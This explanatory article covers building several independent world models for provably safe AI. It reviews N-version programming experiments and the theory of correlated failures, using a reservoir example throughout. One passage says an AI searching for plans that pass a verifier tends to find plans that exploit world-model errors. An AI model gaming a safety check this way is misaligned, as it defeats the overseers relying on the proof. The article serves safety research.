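# Building World Models Several Times Over: N-Version Modeling and How Independent the Versions Can Be

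## What does it mean to build a world model more than once?

N-version modeling means having several builders separately model the same thing and then comparing the results. The builders can be teams of people, AI systems or different methods. The name follows N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s for catching software mistakes. The idea matters in AI safety because of a proposal to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe. Such a proof depends on a world model, a mathematical or executable description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. If the model is wrong, the system can still do harm even if the proof has no errors. A second model built separately from the first helps only to the extent that its builders avoid the first builders' mistakes.

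### What a safety proof is about

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot give high confidence that an AI system is safe, because testers can always miss something. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. The researchers propose a quantitative guarantee instead, made from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

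A small invented example shows what each of these does. An AI system operates the two gates of a reservoir. (Dams and water supply are among the infrastructure that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to secure.) The world model is a water-balance equation:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ surface area

The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in this case that the water never rises above 10.0 m. The verifier is a procedure that runs the AI's plan for the gates through the equation and either proves that the plan meets the specification or bounds how far it does.

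Suppose a reservoir has a surface area of 2 km², its water level is 9.4 m, and a storm will bring in 150 cubic meters of water a second for six hours. The AI plans to open both gates, which release 50 cubic meters a second each. The reservoir then gains 50 cubic meters a second, so the level rises 9 cm an hour and reaches 9.94 m after six hours. The verifier passes the plan with a correct proof.

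Then one gate jams shut. The level now rises 18 cm an hour, passes 10.0 m after three hours and twenty minutes, and reaches 10.48 m by the end of the storm. The arithmetic and the proof are correct, but the model is wrong because its equation has no term for a jammed gate, so the proof doesn't protect anyone downstream.

The formal version of the scheme has the same gap. A policy π is a rule that picks the AI's actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model is a function

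m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. (A set, because some things have odds that nobody knows.) The safety specification ψ(π, m) gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. All of this refers to m. The reservoir itself appears nowhere.

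Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people must be able to trust the world model, and they show in a simple case how doubt about it weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step. A plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, that is about 98% over a week and about 42% over a year. These are lower bounds, since the model can be wrong without a flood resulting. The proof can't supply ε, because it is only about the model. A second model from a different builder might provide evidence about ε before an accident does.

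The paper's Definition 3.1 allows the guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, and likewise for safety specifications. The definition puts no condition on who builds the models, so building them separately is an extra requirement. One engineer could write the water-balance equation once, let the surface area vary between 1.9 and 2.1 km², and have infinitely many models, none of which would include a jammed gate.

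### When an AI writes the model

Engineers can write world models by hand when they know or control the environment, as they have for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may not be possible for systems as complex as an economy or a sensitive ecosystem. One of their alternatives is to have large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes randomness. They see getting such a model to predict accurately as the main challenge.

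Under this scheme, nobody needs to understand the AI that runs the gates, because the guarantee holds if the verifier passes its plan. People have to trust the world model instead. If an AI wrote that model, they are again trusting an AI's output, but now it is a long program about hydrology rather than a gate setting. A mistake in the program is also more serious, because it affects every plan the verifier checks against it.

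Human experts should audit the program, but an auditor who reads the water-balance equation term by term will find every term correct, even though none of them accounts for the jammed gate. A second builder, working from scratch, might have thought of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for the other half of the problem, the safety specification. They propose that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ.

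### Copies and versions

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA described N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same written specification, without contact with one another. All N programs run on the same inputs, and a rule, which engineers call adjudication, combines their outputs, usually by majority vote. Engineers hope the teams will make different mistakes, so that the majority outvotes whichever program is wrong. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among later uses.

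Writing a program several times takes far more work than copying it, but a mistake in the design is present in every copy, and the same input will trigger it in all of them. Copies do help when hardware wears out, because two identical chips rarely wear out in the same second.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with one active and the other on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the two had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The standby unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, leaving the steering computer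 with no working unit to switch to. The Board traced the drastic response of shutting down a unit to the Ariane program's culture of addressing only random hardware failures, for which an identical backup is a sensible remedy.

When two units fail together on the same input, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Design diversity, which means using versions that were designed and built differently, is meant to prevent this. It might have saved the rocket. But the project partners had reused the software from Ariane 4, which flew more slowly in the horizontal direction at that stage, and had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. A second team working from the same specification would have had no warning of the higher velocities either.

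### Three models of one reservoir

Now let three builders model the reservoir, each in a different way.

The water-balance equation tracks volume. It is exact about water and assumes that the gates do what the AI commands.

Another builder fits a statistical model to the gauge records, predicting the next level from past levels, rainfall and gate settings. The model contains no law of physics, but it can pick up effects that the equation leaves out, such as seepage or the delay between rain and inflow, if they show up in the records. It has little basis for predicting the level in a storm bigger than any on record.

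The last builder writes an automaton, a model with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. It divides the level into coarse bands, and each gate can be working, stuck open or stuck shut. It represents the water crudely, but a computer can search every sequence of gate faults the rules allow, including the one that took the level to 10.48 m.

These are three versions in the N-version sense, but the original method does not carry over to them unchanged. In N-version programming, the specification states what a program must do. (A safety specification, by contrast, states which outcomes are acceptable.) If two programs give clearly different answers to the same input, normally at least one is wrong or the specification was ambiguous. The people modeling the reservoir have no such specification. They have a reservoir and a purpose, and each decides which quantities to track,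 in how much detail and over what time step. When the equation gives 9.94 m and the automaton gives "possibly above 10.0 m", neither is necessarily wrong, because the automaton allows for something that the equation ignores.

This freedom spares world-model builders one source of shared faults. In the early programming experiments that Bishop reviews, the shared specification was the major cause of the faults that versions had in common, mostly because it was incomplete or ambiguous. World-model builders may still share textbooks, data and habits of thought, however.

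The oracle, the reference answer used to judge whether a version is right or wrong, also changes. Programming experimenters often use a "golden" program that they trust to be correct, and they can compare every version with it on as many inputs as they like. For a world model, the oracle is the world. Modelers can observe only one outcome at a time, and only for the gate settings that somebody chose. They observe an outcome for the worst storms perhaps once in a career.

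### What "independent" can mean

People call two versions independent when the builders did not communicate, when the products differ, or when the failures are statistically unrelated. People can easily shift from one of these claims to another, usually to the one that is hardest to establish.

A manager can keep the builders from communicating by controlling who talks to whom, but that guarantees little about how different their models will be. Three hydrologists who never speak to each other may well all write down the water-balance equation, since they all learned it as students.

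An inspector can check whether the products differ by reading them. The equation and the automaton have hardly a line in common. But suppose both builders took the surface area from the same old survey, and silt has since filled the shallow edges, so that the true figure is 1.6 km² rather than 2 km². Both models then make the water rise a fifth too slowly. Even with both gates working, the real level in the storm reaches about 10.08 m, while the equation still gives 9.94 m. The statistical model would probably avoid this error, because its builder fitted it to levels the gauge recorded.

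Failure independence is a claim about probabilities. For a world model, count it as a failure when the model keeps the water within 10.0 m and the real water goes above. (False alarms are errors too, but cheaper ones.) Draw an input at random from the situations the reservoir will meet, and write P(A) and P(B) for the chances that models A and B fail on it. Their failures are independent if

P(A and B both fail) = P(A) × P(B)

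If versions A and B fail independently, learning that A has failed gives no reason to expect that B has failed too. Bishop calls this "a much stronger assumption" than assuming that separate development produces different faults.

Independence is also very valuable. If A and B each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components, such as different sensors on a self-driving car. Two components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², provided their failures are independent. But if even one in ten of A's failures is also a failure of B, the pair fails together on one input in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as under independence. Bishop measures this with a dependency factor, the actual rate of joint failure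 divided by the rate under independence. It is 1 for independent versions and 100 in this case, and it can fall below 1 when versions tend to fail on different inputs.

Keeping the builders separate, however strictly, does not by itself make the formula true. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in 1986 on 27 separately written programs and rejected it with high confidence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one, but no agreement on how large the gain is.

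Nobody could directly measure how often two models of the reservoir fail together. That would take many cases in which the right answer is known and at least one model got it wrong, and a reservoir with that many failures would soon be taken out of service. Software is easier to study because experimenters can write dozens of versions of the same program, run them on a million inputs and count how often they fail together.

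## Do separately written programs fail independently?

The 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested did not fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the programs, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Earlier experimenters had built several versions of a program, but none had set out to test independence. Two of those groups counted an answer as correct whenever their two versions agreed, so they could have missed any error that both versions shared.

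### The Launch Interceptor program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that the task came from an aerospace company. The program reads the positions of up to 100 radar echoes, as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It first checks fifteen conditions. For example, one is true if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, another if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius, and another if three consecutive points form an angle far enough from a straight line. A 15-by-15 table in the input specifies which pairs of conditions to join with AND or OR. The program derives fifteen final values from the results and launches the interceptor only if all of them are true.

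Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote the program alone, in Pascal. Most were working on bachelor's or master's degrees. Knight and Leveson told them to work as separate companies would, using any reference books they liked but not discussing the project with each other. Students sent questions about the specification by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone got the answer. There were few such questions, because researchers had used an earlier experiment to find and remove ambiguities, the usual source of shared faults.

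For debugging, each student had fifteen sample inputs with the right answers. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because using the same cases for every program would have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson checked each program's output against that of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million test cases. On each input a program produced 241 true-or-false results: a 15-by-15 grid, a list of fifteen and the launch decision. A program failed if any result differed from the gold program's or if it crashed. To keep rounding differences from counting as failures, Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, which compared only the first six significant digits.

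Fifteen computers ran the million random inputs, on and off, from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

| Failures in a million inputs | Versions (number of failures) |
|---|---|
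| None | 2, 4, 5, 10, 15, 27 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 (2), 13 (4), 9 (53), 16 (62), 7 (71), 23 (80), 21 (92), 25 (97) |
| 100 to 999 | 18 (115), 24 (260), 19 (264), 17 (269), 8 (323), 12 (427), 11 (554), 26 (883), 20 (936) |
| 1,000 or more | 6 (1,149), 14 (1,368), 3 (2,297), 22 (9,656) |

### How many shared failures should there have been?

Independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so Knight and Leveson needed to know how often. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they tried to refute, was that the programs fail independently and that each has the same chance of failing on every input. Call those chances p₁ to p₂₇. Then the probability that no program fails on a given input is

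P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all the programs of P₀ × pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ). What remains is the probability that two or more fail together:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Putting the observed failure rates into these formulas gives a P_more of about 0.000127, or about 127 shared failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Exactly two of the 27 programs failed on 551 of those inputs, three on 343, four on 242, five on 73, six on 32, seven on 12, and eight on two.

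To judge whether luck could explain the excess, they computed

z = (K − n × P_more) ÷ √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

where K is the observed number of shared failures and n the number of inputs. This measures the excess in standard deviations. The excess is about 1,128 and one standard deviation is about 11, so z is about 100. (Knight and Leveson give 100.51.) A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

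The total doesn't show how much the dependence varied between pairs of programs. Knight and Leveson published the number of joint failures for every pairing of a Virginia program with an Irvine program. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates together, and then by the number of tests, gives the number of joint failures expected if the programs failed independently.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
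|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 7 never failed unless version 12 failed too, and the same was true of 8 and 20, even though the programmers in each pair were on opposite sides of the United States. Version 22 accounted for about half of all the failures, mostly on inputs that the other versions handled correctly, and versions 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other. Someone choosing two of these programs to check against each other could not have known in advance whether they would fail together or almost independently.

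### What the students got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They had expected this kind of overlap. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would make no difference with perfect arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 180 degrees, and the comparison function ignored everything after the sixth digit. Angles of 3.1411 and 3.1415 radians differ, but both their cosines are −1 to six digits. The programs therefore gave wrong answers on borderline cases.

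More than one student also mishandled the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at the second point listed is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points along the line, and these students handled only one case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another only 37, because they used the test differently, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed the two mistakes to the students misunderstanding some numerical analysis and some geometry, rather than to the specification.

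When programmers make the same mistake, their programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found that apparently different mistakes also produced correlated failures. They attributed this to special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution.

Suppose three radar points lie almost on a line. One student's program gets the angle they form slightly wrong. Another student's program computes the angle correctly but miscalculates the circle through the points, which becomes enormous as the points approach a line. The two programs contain different mistakes, but the same input triggers both.

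In work reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Knight and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs that caused failure for two of the faults, varying two input coordinates and holding the rest fixed. At the resolution they used, these inputs formed solid patches in which the program never gave a right answer. The patches differed so much in size that one could be mapped in steps of 0.2, while the other needed steps of a millionth. Random testing would be unlikely to hit the smaller patch. If two programs have patches that overlap, both fail on the inputs in the overlap.

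Brilliant and her colleagues doubted that minor changes to how the programmers worked would have prevented much of this. The main proponents of N-version programming disagreed.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

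Joseph dismissed the experiment as a classroom assignment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that all the university experiments had used students, including those at UCLA, where Avizienis taught. Avizienis's students had been paid and had worked in pairs over a summer instead of during term, but it was hard to see why these differences would stop them making similar mistakes. Professionals might even make less varied errors than students. One of the Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, but wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student who had none. That is only one programmer, though, and none of these experiments can show how a set of professional teams would have done.

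Avizienis made a more serious objection, that Knight and Leveson had not followed a rigorous enough process. He saw N-version programming as a procedure with strict rules for isolation, communication and documentation, and conjectured that following it in full would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition and that their programs were better than his group's. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs.

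The critics also had their own result, from six UCLA teams that had written flight-control programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters in a voting system, and nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs' failures were independent. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical to each other, a far higher share than before. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, so the teams had little room to differ.

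The evidence on whether better testing removes shared faults is mixed. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested that whoever writes the tests tends to overlook the same cases as the programmers. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, however, found that proper testing would easily have caught most of the similar faults in its twenty programs. Similar faults appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial. Only two of the seven were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

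Lyu later helped run a flight-control experiment with a stricter process and much heavier testing. According to Bishop, eleven of its twelve programs had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests. The critics seem to have been right that a better process leaves fewer shared faults, but this doesn't show that the remaining failures are independent. After the first round of tests, three of those programs voting together failed about 13 times less often than a single one, or 58 times less often counting the voting system's ability to correct errors.

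Avizienis and Lyu also complained that the Launch Interceptor problem was too small, with a specification of six pages and programs as short as 327 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA programs were small too, at a little over a thousand lines, since engineers call a program medium-sized at 50,000 lines or more. They had claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and said it might or might not fail for others.

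Bishop gives a better reason to think the Launch Interceptor problem is unusual. Many of its conditions are met if at least one set of points has some property. If a program misjudges one set, the mistake stays hidden whenever another set has the property. Two programs with unrelated errors will then both give correct answers on most inputs and both fail on the few where no other set hides the mistake. Bishop thinks this could multiply the rate of joint failure by ten or a hundred, which would make the problem "something of a 'worst case'".

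Joseph's last objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any two failures on the same input. They replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result is either true or false, so two programs that are both wrong about one must agree. This means the majorities that failed were, at least in part, agreeing on wrong answers.

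### A second test, at NASA

Avizienis also objected to the word "experiment", arguing that it implied a repeatable procedure. Knight and Leveson had published their whole specification. The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used it in 2026 to repeat the study with programs written by language models. NASA had tested the same hypothesis much earlier, with human programmers and a different problem.

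That study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), used twenty versions of an aerospace program, each written by a team of two at one of four universities. The program calculates acceleration from redundant sensors and has to detect and ignore those that have failed. Kelly, one of the critics, was among the researchers. After running about 921,000 inputs, they too rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

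Unrelated faults also made programs fail together here. Bishop describes two such faults in the part of the program that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to take effect when a sensor's status changed, so the shared failures came in bursts.

The benefit of voting varied widely between sets of three programs. Depending on the operating conditions, 60% to 80% of the possible trios masked every failure, usually because at least two of the three programs had no faults. But about one trio in ten cut the failure rate by 20% or less, so a buyer, who gets only one trio, could see little benefit.

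### Three ordinary programs or one good one?

Extra versions can still be useful. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that money is better spent on several versions than on one. He concluded that several diverse programs running in parallel are more reliable than even the best single program, and cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reconstructs the argument and tests it on the two experiments. In the Knight-Leveson data, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and at least two programs in a trio failed on about 37. Majority voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the same failure rates would have given about one failure in a million, a factor of more than 600. Hatton's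 point is that few managers could match even a factor of 19 by tripling the budget of a single program.

The comparison depends on how much reliability that extra money buys. Suppose a company can write a program that fails on one input in a thousand. If tripling the budget for that program would cut its failures to a third, three programs are the better purchase, even if their failures are as correlated as those of the students' programs. If tripling the budget would pay for enough testing and formal verification to cut failures to a hundredth, the single program would be more reliable than the three correlated programs. It would still be less reliable than three programs that failed independently, which together would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

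In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Pike (2009) favors writing a single program. He cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, which concluded that a project with limited time and money should almost always spend it all on one reliable program rather than divide it among three, even if the faults are uncorrelated. Pike accepts that N-version programming improves reliability, but thinks other protections, such as redundancy in the architecture of the whole system, improve it more. Hardly anyone has compared the options directly. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one university experiment that had tried, Shimeall and Leveson's.

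Littlewood and his colleagues also worry that Hatton's factor of 19 may not carry over to other programs. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs got better. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and his colleagues removed the worst programs from the Knight-Leveson set one at a time. Removing version 22 halved the average failure rate of a single program but barely helped the trios, because that version had mostly failed alone, so the factor dropped from 19 to 11. It was 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. Overall this fits Hatton's expectation, but the NASA data mostly do not. In the operating condition where single programs failed least, about 38 times in a million, voting improved on them by a factor of only two. In another, where they failed over a hundred times as often, the factor was 64.

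Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as Littlewood and colleagues admit. They conclude that a developer cannot assume extra versions will be worth their cost without measuring how strongly the versions' failures depend on each other, and they consider how to measure this an open problem. It is hardest to measure for systems whose failure would do the most harm. US aviation rules, for example, require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

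## Why do separate builders fail on the same inputs?

Separate builders fail on the same inputs mainly because some inputs are harder to get right than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assumed that the builders have no influence on each other. They proved that even then, two versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

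### The difficulty function

Suppose everyone who could write a certain program writes it, and we run all the versions on one input, x. The proportion that fail is the input's difficulty, θ(x), which is also the probability that a version picked at random fails on x.

"Difficulty" covers anything that makes builders go wrong, including things that are easy to model once someone thinks of them. For example, a jammed gate is easy to model, but if nine in ten hydrologists would leave it out, a storm that floods the reservoir because a gate jams has a difficulty of about 0.9.

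E[θ] is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the average failure rate, the chance that a random version fails on a random input.

Now pick two versions separately and run both on the same input x. Neither builder influenced the other, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². For any one input, then, the failures really are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so we have to average over all of them:

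P(both fail) = E[θ²]

Independence would require this to equal (E[θ])², the average failure rate multiplied by itself. To see how far apart the two are, write μ for E[θ] and take the variance of θ, which is its average squared distance from μ:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − μ)²] = E[θ²] − 2μE[θ] + μ² = E[θ²] − μ²

Rearranging gives the Eckhardt-Lee result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. So versions built in isolation fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

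Separate builders can fail on the same inputs for the same reason that two similar coins can land tails together more often than independence predicts. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%, because both coins are always tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

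### How much difference it makes

With coins the difference is small, but with rare failures it can be enormous. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with a θ of 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with a θ of 0.1. The average failure rate is

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0011², or about 1.2 inputs in a million. In fact they fail together on

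E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001

or about 100 inputs in a million. That is some 83 times as many, even though the builders worked in perfect isolation. Almost all of these joint failures are on the hard inputs.

With the same numbers, if one version fails on an input, there is a 91% chance that the input was one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second version also fails on it rises from 0.11% to about 9%. R. P. Hughes published a similar model for hardware in 1987. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) illustrates it with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

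The average failure rate doesn't measure how strongly failures depend on each other. If every input had a θ of 0.1, programs would fail on 10% of inputs on average, but their failures would be independent. The programs in the example are about ninety times more reliable, yet their failures are strongly dependent.

Adding versions reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a hypothetical distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable. In it, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input has more than a 10% chance of making a given version fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions voting together would bring the rate below one in a billion, but with this distribution it takes seventeen.

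If more than half of all builders would fail on an input, a majority vote fails more often than a single version. On an input with a θ of 0.6, a single version fails 60% of the time, a majority of three versions 65% and a majority of five 68%, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. This matters for world models because a whole profession may leave out the same thing. If nine hydrologists in ten would forget the jammed gate, adding more hydrologists to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely.

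### Two methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all builders work in the same way, so one difficulty function describes them all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. A project can require its teams to use different methods, and what is hard with one method may be easy with another.

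Write θA(x) for the chance that a version built by method A fails on x, and θB(x) for method B. If the builders are isolated, the chance that one version of each kind fails on x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance of that function, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

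Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions can do better than independence. In the example, suppose method B also has 1% of inputs with a θ of 0.1, but a different 1%. Now no input is hard for both methods:

E[θA θB] = 0.98 × 0.0001² + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000002

The two versions fail together on about 0.2 inputs in a million, a sixth of what independence predicts.

This works only if the hard inputs barely overlap. In every row of the table below, each version has an average failure rate of 0.0011.

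| Hard inputs of the two methods | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All the same | 100 |
| A tenth the same | 10 |
| A hundredth the same | 1.2 (as with independence) |
| None the same | 0.2 |

If two methods share even a tenth of their hard inputs, versions built by different methods fail together eight times as often as independent versions would, but only a tenth as often as two versions built by the same method. Using a different method can therefore be well worth it even if the versions are far from independent.

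Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θA θB] can never exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs, but it can still be worse than the better one. Suppose method B fails 20% of the time on A's hard inputs and 50% of the time on some hard inputs of its own. Both versions in the mixed pair then fail on about 200 inputs in a million, twice as many as with two versions built by method A.

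Mixing methods can also make results worse when the versions vote, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Suppose there are three kinds of dangerous storm. Method A always misses the first and second kinds, method B the second and third, and method C the first and third. Three models built by method A catch the third kind, but a mixed set with one model from each method misses every kind by two votes to one. If the owner instead acts on any model's warning, the mixed set catches every storm, because one of its models is always right.

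Negative covariance sometimes occurs. Bishop describes an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults coincided far less often than they would have if they were independent. A fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1, while a fault in the same function of the other program could only produce a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong together. Similarly, a reservoir model that only overestimates the level will never miss the same flood as one that only underestimates it.

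Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight-Leveson experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and they currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### Which assumptions strain for world models

Both results depend on three assumptions: that the mix of inputs stays fixed, that each version is either right or wrong on each input, and that builders produce versions as if drawing them at random from a population. All three are reasonable for the Launch Interceptor programs but harder to defend for models of a reservoir.

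Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In a reservoir, today's level depends on what happened yesterday, and storms may get worse over the decades. The AI also chooses the gate settings, and if it searches for plans that pass the verifier, it will tend to find plans that pass because the model is wrong. Worse storms or this kind of search could raise the share of hard inputs. If the share in the example rose from 1% to 5%, joint failures would rise from 100 to 500 in a million, even if neither model changed.

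A complete enough specification determines whether a program's answer is right, but a reservoir model is always off by some amount, so somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Counting only missed floods solves this, but θ then depends on the safety specification as well as on the builders. If the owner lowers the limit from 10.0 m to 9.9 m, different storms become hard, and two models that rarely failed together may start to do so often.

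One part of the assumption about random drawing is that there is a population to draw from. Eckhardt and Lee allow this population to be imaginary, made up of whatever builders would produce if the project were repeated many times. Their results are averages over that population, and a particular pair can be much better or worse than average, as Knight and Leveson's pairs were. The owner of a reservoir has one set of models and will never repeat the project, so the average may not describe that set.

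The original formula also assumes that the draws are separate. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and examine what breaks it. It breaks when an event during the project could have gone differently and affects both builders, such as a clarification of the specification or a choice of test cases. Perhaps surprisingly, a shared education does not break it. If hydrologists all learned the same equation, the inputs that it handles badly have a high θ for all of them, and the formula already takes that into account.

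The old survey of the reservoir's surface area is an example. Suppose the owner is equally likely to send both builders the old survey or a new one. Some builders would check the old figure, so with that survey each has a 20% chance of producing a model that misses a certain storm. With the new survey, neither model misses it. Before the survey is chosen, each model has a 10% chance of missing the storm, so independence predicts that both will miss it 1% of the time. In fact, both miss it 2% of the time, which is half of 20% × 20%. The failures are now dependent even for this one storm, and Salako and Strigini add a second covariance to the formula to account for this dependence.

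Keeping the builders apart is not always the best policy. An owner who gave both builders the new survey would influence both, but neither model would then miss the storm. Salako and Strigini argue that communication can improve the individual versions enough to make the pair better, even if their failures become more correlated. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyzes the same trade-off in shared testing, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

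Language models fit parts of this account better than people do. A developer who gives the same model the same prompt a hundred times, in separate sessions, is drawing versions at random from one population. Different language models are more like Littlewood and Miller's different methods, but they may share many hard inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the confounders in their experiment.

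### Why θ is hard to measure

To estimate θ for a single input, a developer would have to run many separately built versions on it and count the failures. Most projects have two or three versions at most. Developers may know what kinds of mistakes people tend to make with a particular method, but as Littlewood and colleagues point out, they can't infer from this how often those mistakes will cause failures in use.

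Testing one version for a long time does not help much either. It estimates that version's average failure rate. That rate is 0.0011 in every row of the table above, while joint failures range from 0.2 to 100 in a million.

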